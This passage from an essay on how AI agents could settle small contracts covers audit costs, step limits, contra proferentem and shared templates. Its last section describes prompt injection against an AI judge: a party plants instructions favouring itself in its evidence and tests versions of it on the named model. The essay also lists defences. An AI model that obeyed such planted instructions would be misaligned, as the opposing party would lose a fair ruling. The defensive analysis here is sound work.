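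The attack also works beyond GKR. Many newer systems turn a program into a list of equations and prove that the equations hold. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) shows that a cheat who controls the program can exploit some of these systems, including variants of Spartan and Aurora, if the first hash covers the program but not the equations. Hashing the equations instead makes the system as secure as if no program had generated them, but doesn't fix any weakness in the underlying system.

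Two agents could also add a random number to every hash and draw it jointly after B has committed to the program and all of its inputs. The program then has no access to the number, so it can't predict r. The order matters because if B could still supply an input after the draw, B could use that input to pass the number to the program.

### Making the check too expensive

B can also leave the check accurate but make it unaffordable. Suppose B supplies the simulation and sets its time steps a hundred times shorter than necessary. The answer hardly changes, but a run now costs $10,000 instead of $100. The cost of the best audit plan grows with the square root of C, so it rises tenfold. The table uses the earlier figures of a $20 stake and money tied up for a week.

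| Cost of a full run | Best audit rate | Deposit | Total cost of settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.414% | $1,394 | $2.81 |
| $1,000 | 0.447% | $4,452 | $8.92 |
| $10,000 | 0.141% | $14,122 | $28.26 |

If a run costs $10,000, settling the agreement costs more than the payment. A would refuse to sign if it noticed this, but it might have agreed to terms meant for a $100 run. If the escrow program collects $2 per claim for audits, it can afford to check only one claim in 5,000. With a $980 deposit, a false claim would earn B $19.80 on average.

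If B has a shortcut, it can make the check longer without doing more work itself. In the procedure that squares a number and adds 1, B could replace a million rounds with a hundred million. A would then need a hundred times as much computation, while B could still tell immediately that the last number is odd.

B can make the check slower as well as more expensive. Each round of that procedure needs the result of the previous one, so hiring more computers doesn't make it faster. If a run takes a month and the challenge period is one day, no honest challenger can finish before the deadline.

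In the extreme case the program never stops. B's program might try whole numbers in order and output its answer only if it finds a number with a certain property. A checker who has run it for a month can't tell whether the answer is a day away or doesn't exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, so A can't screen out all such programs before signing.

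### Limits, caps and charges

Counting steps and stopping at a limit solves the last problem. Ethereum does this by charging a fee, called gas, for every operation. The user sets a maximum in advance, and a program that reaches it stops, though the user still pays. Two agents can set a similar limit by making the condition "the program outputs YES within a trillion steps". This condition always has a definite answer, which anyone can find by running the program for at most a trillion steps.

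The count of steps has to reflect how much work each step takes. In 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum down by filling blocks with operations that used little gas but made every computer on the network read from its disk. Ethereum's developers responded by raising the gas charge for those operations.

With a limit of a trillion steps, B can still use all of them, so the agents should choose a limit that suits the stake. If they are willing to spend at most K on settling, a run can cost up to about K²/(4rS) under the audit formula. For the bracket, that is about $112 if K is $3 and $1,250 if K is $10. An honest B that has already run the program can also state how many steps it took, and the agents can base the audit fee on that number.

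The agents may also want a cap in dollars, because the price of computing can change between signing and settlement. A dollar cap can leave a check unfinished, so the contract must state who wins in that case. If the claimant wins, B has an incentive to write programs that hit the cap. If the claimant always loses, A could write an acceptance test that is too slow to finish under the cap, then keep the bracket without paying for it. The contract should therefore state that whoever wrote the program loses, and that the deal is cancelled if the two agents wrote it together.

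Charging the chooser for checks discourages padding before it happens. With a fixed audit rate of 2 per cent, a $100 run would cost B $2 a claim and a $10,000 run would cost it $200, far more than it could gain. The charge should depend on the number of steps a checker has to run, since B's own cost may be close to zero. It also needs some safeguards:

- The random draw must decide which claims to check. If A could order checks at B's expense, it could threaten to run up a large bill unless B gave up its payment.
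- The escrow program must collect the charge in advance, like a deposit.
- B must not own the firm that does the checks, or it would be paying itself.

### Wording with two readings

Even when a check is cheap and accurate, the agents can still disagree about what they agreed to check. Suppose B promises that a bracket will survive "ten years of load", which could mean eight hours a day or continuous load. The bracket survives the first but cracks under the second. If a judge chose between the two readings by coin toss, B would earn $10 on average from such a bracket, so it would gain by keeping the phrase vague.

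Courts in many countries have a rule for this, called *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings, the court prefers the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. B would then have to meet the continuous-load test, so B has a reason to write "eight hours a day" if it means that. Courts often apply the rule to insurance policies, which the insurer writes and the customer can only accept or refuse. They generally use it only when other ways of finding the meaning have failed, and they give it less weight when two experienced parties negotiated the wording.

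The rule suits small agreements because the judge only has to decide whether both readings are reasonable, not what the parties had in mind. But A has an incentive to hunt for strained readings, and might notice an ambiguity before signing and say nothing. The agents could reduce both problems by allowing a short period for questions before signing and making the answers part of the contract. They would also need a signed record of who proposed each clause, since otherwise B could persuade A to "suggest" the vague phrase.

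The rule doesn't settle every dispute about meaning. In the Polymarket disputes, bettors on both sides had accepted terms that someone else wrote, so reading the terms against their author would not have favored either side.

A drafter can also leave a gap by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, the Ethereum Foundation planned a reward for anyone who could attack Fiat–Shamir, implemented with a particular hash function, in any proof system they liked. The foundation asked Rothblum to review the wording before announcing the reward. He thought it was too loose, because cryptographers had known for decades about contrived proof systems that fail with every hash function. Someone might have claimed the reward for an old result, and reading the terms against the foundation, which drafted them, would have favoured the claimant. The discussion that followed Rothblum's review led to the attack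 on GKR.

### Templates

No one would pay an expert to review a $20 agreement, but agents can share a reviewed template. If the review costs $5,000 and 100,000 agreements use the template, the review adds five cents to each. An agent can confirm that its copy is the reviewed version by comparing fingerprints. It then only has to examine the blanks, which the template can restrict to amounts, dates and choices from a list.

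The list can include programs as well as phrases. If B has to choose from bracket simulations that reviewers have already examined, it can't add a hidden hash function or make the program run a hundred times longer. Longfellow's restriction to one specialised computation protects it in much the same way. B can still choose the design that goes into the program, so the agents also need a step limit that holds for every design.

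However, a mistake in a popular template affects every agreement that uses it. A flaw worth $20 in one contract is worth $2 million across 100,000, enough to pay for a very thorough search for such flaws. Whoever writes the template may also favour one side, as a sellers' association probably would. Reviewers should therefore come from both sides, and any party should be able to stop using a template as soon as someone finds a flaw.

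### Text aimed at an AI judge

If an AI model settles disputes about meaning, a party may try to manipulate the model instead of making a better case. A language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, so it may treat part of the evidence as an instruction. B could then win by including a passage in its bracket's documentation that tells the model to rule in B's favor.

If the agents name a fixed model as the judge in advance, both can test how it interprets their terms, but B can also test its evidence on it. At an eighth of a cent per ruling, B could try a thousand versions of its documents for $1.25 and submit the one that works best. The agents can make this harder by choosing the judge at random from an agreed list after both have submitted their evidence. B would then need documents that work on most of the models on the list, which may still be possible if the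 models are similar.

The contract can also limit what the judge reads. A template might allow only measurements and short answers to set questions, and make a party lose if its evidence contains instructions to the judge. A separate program could look for such instructions first, though it will miss some and may flag harmless text. For a $20 payment, the agents may accept that risk. If the same judge decides thousands of agreements, a text that fools it once can be used again, so the agents should have a person or a different kind of model check a random sample of its rulings.
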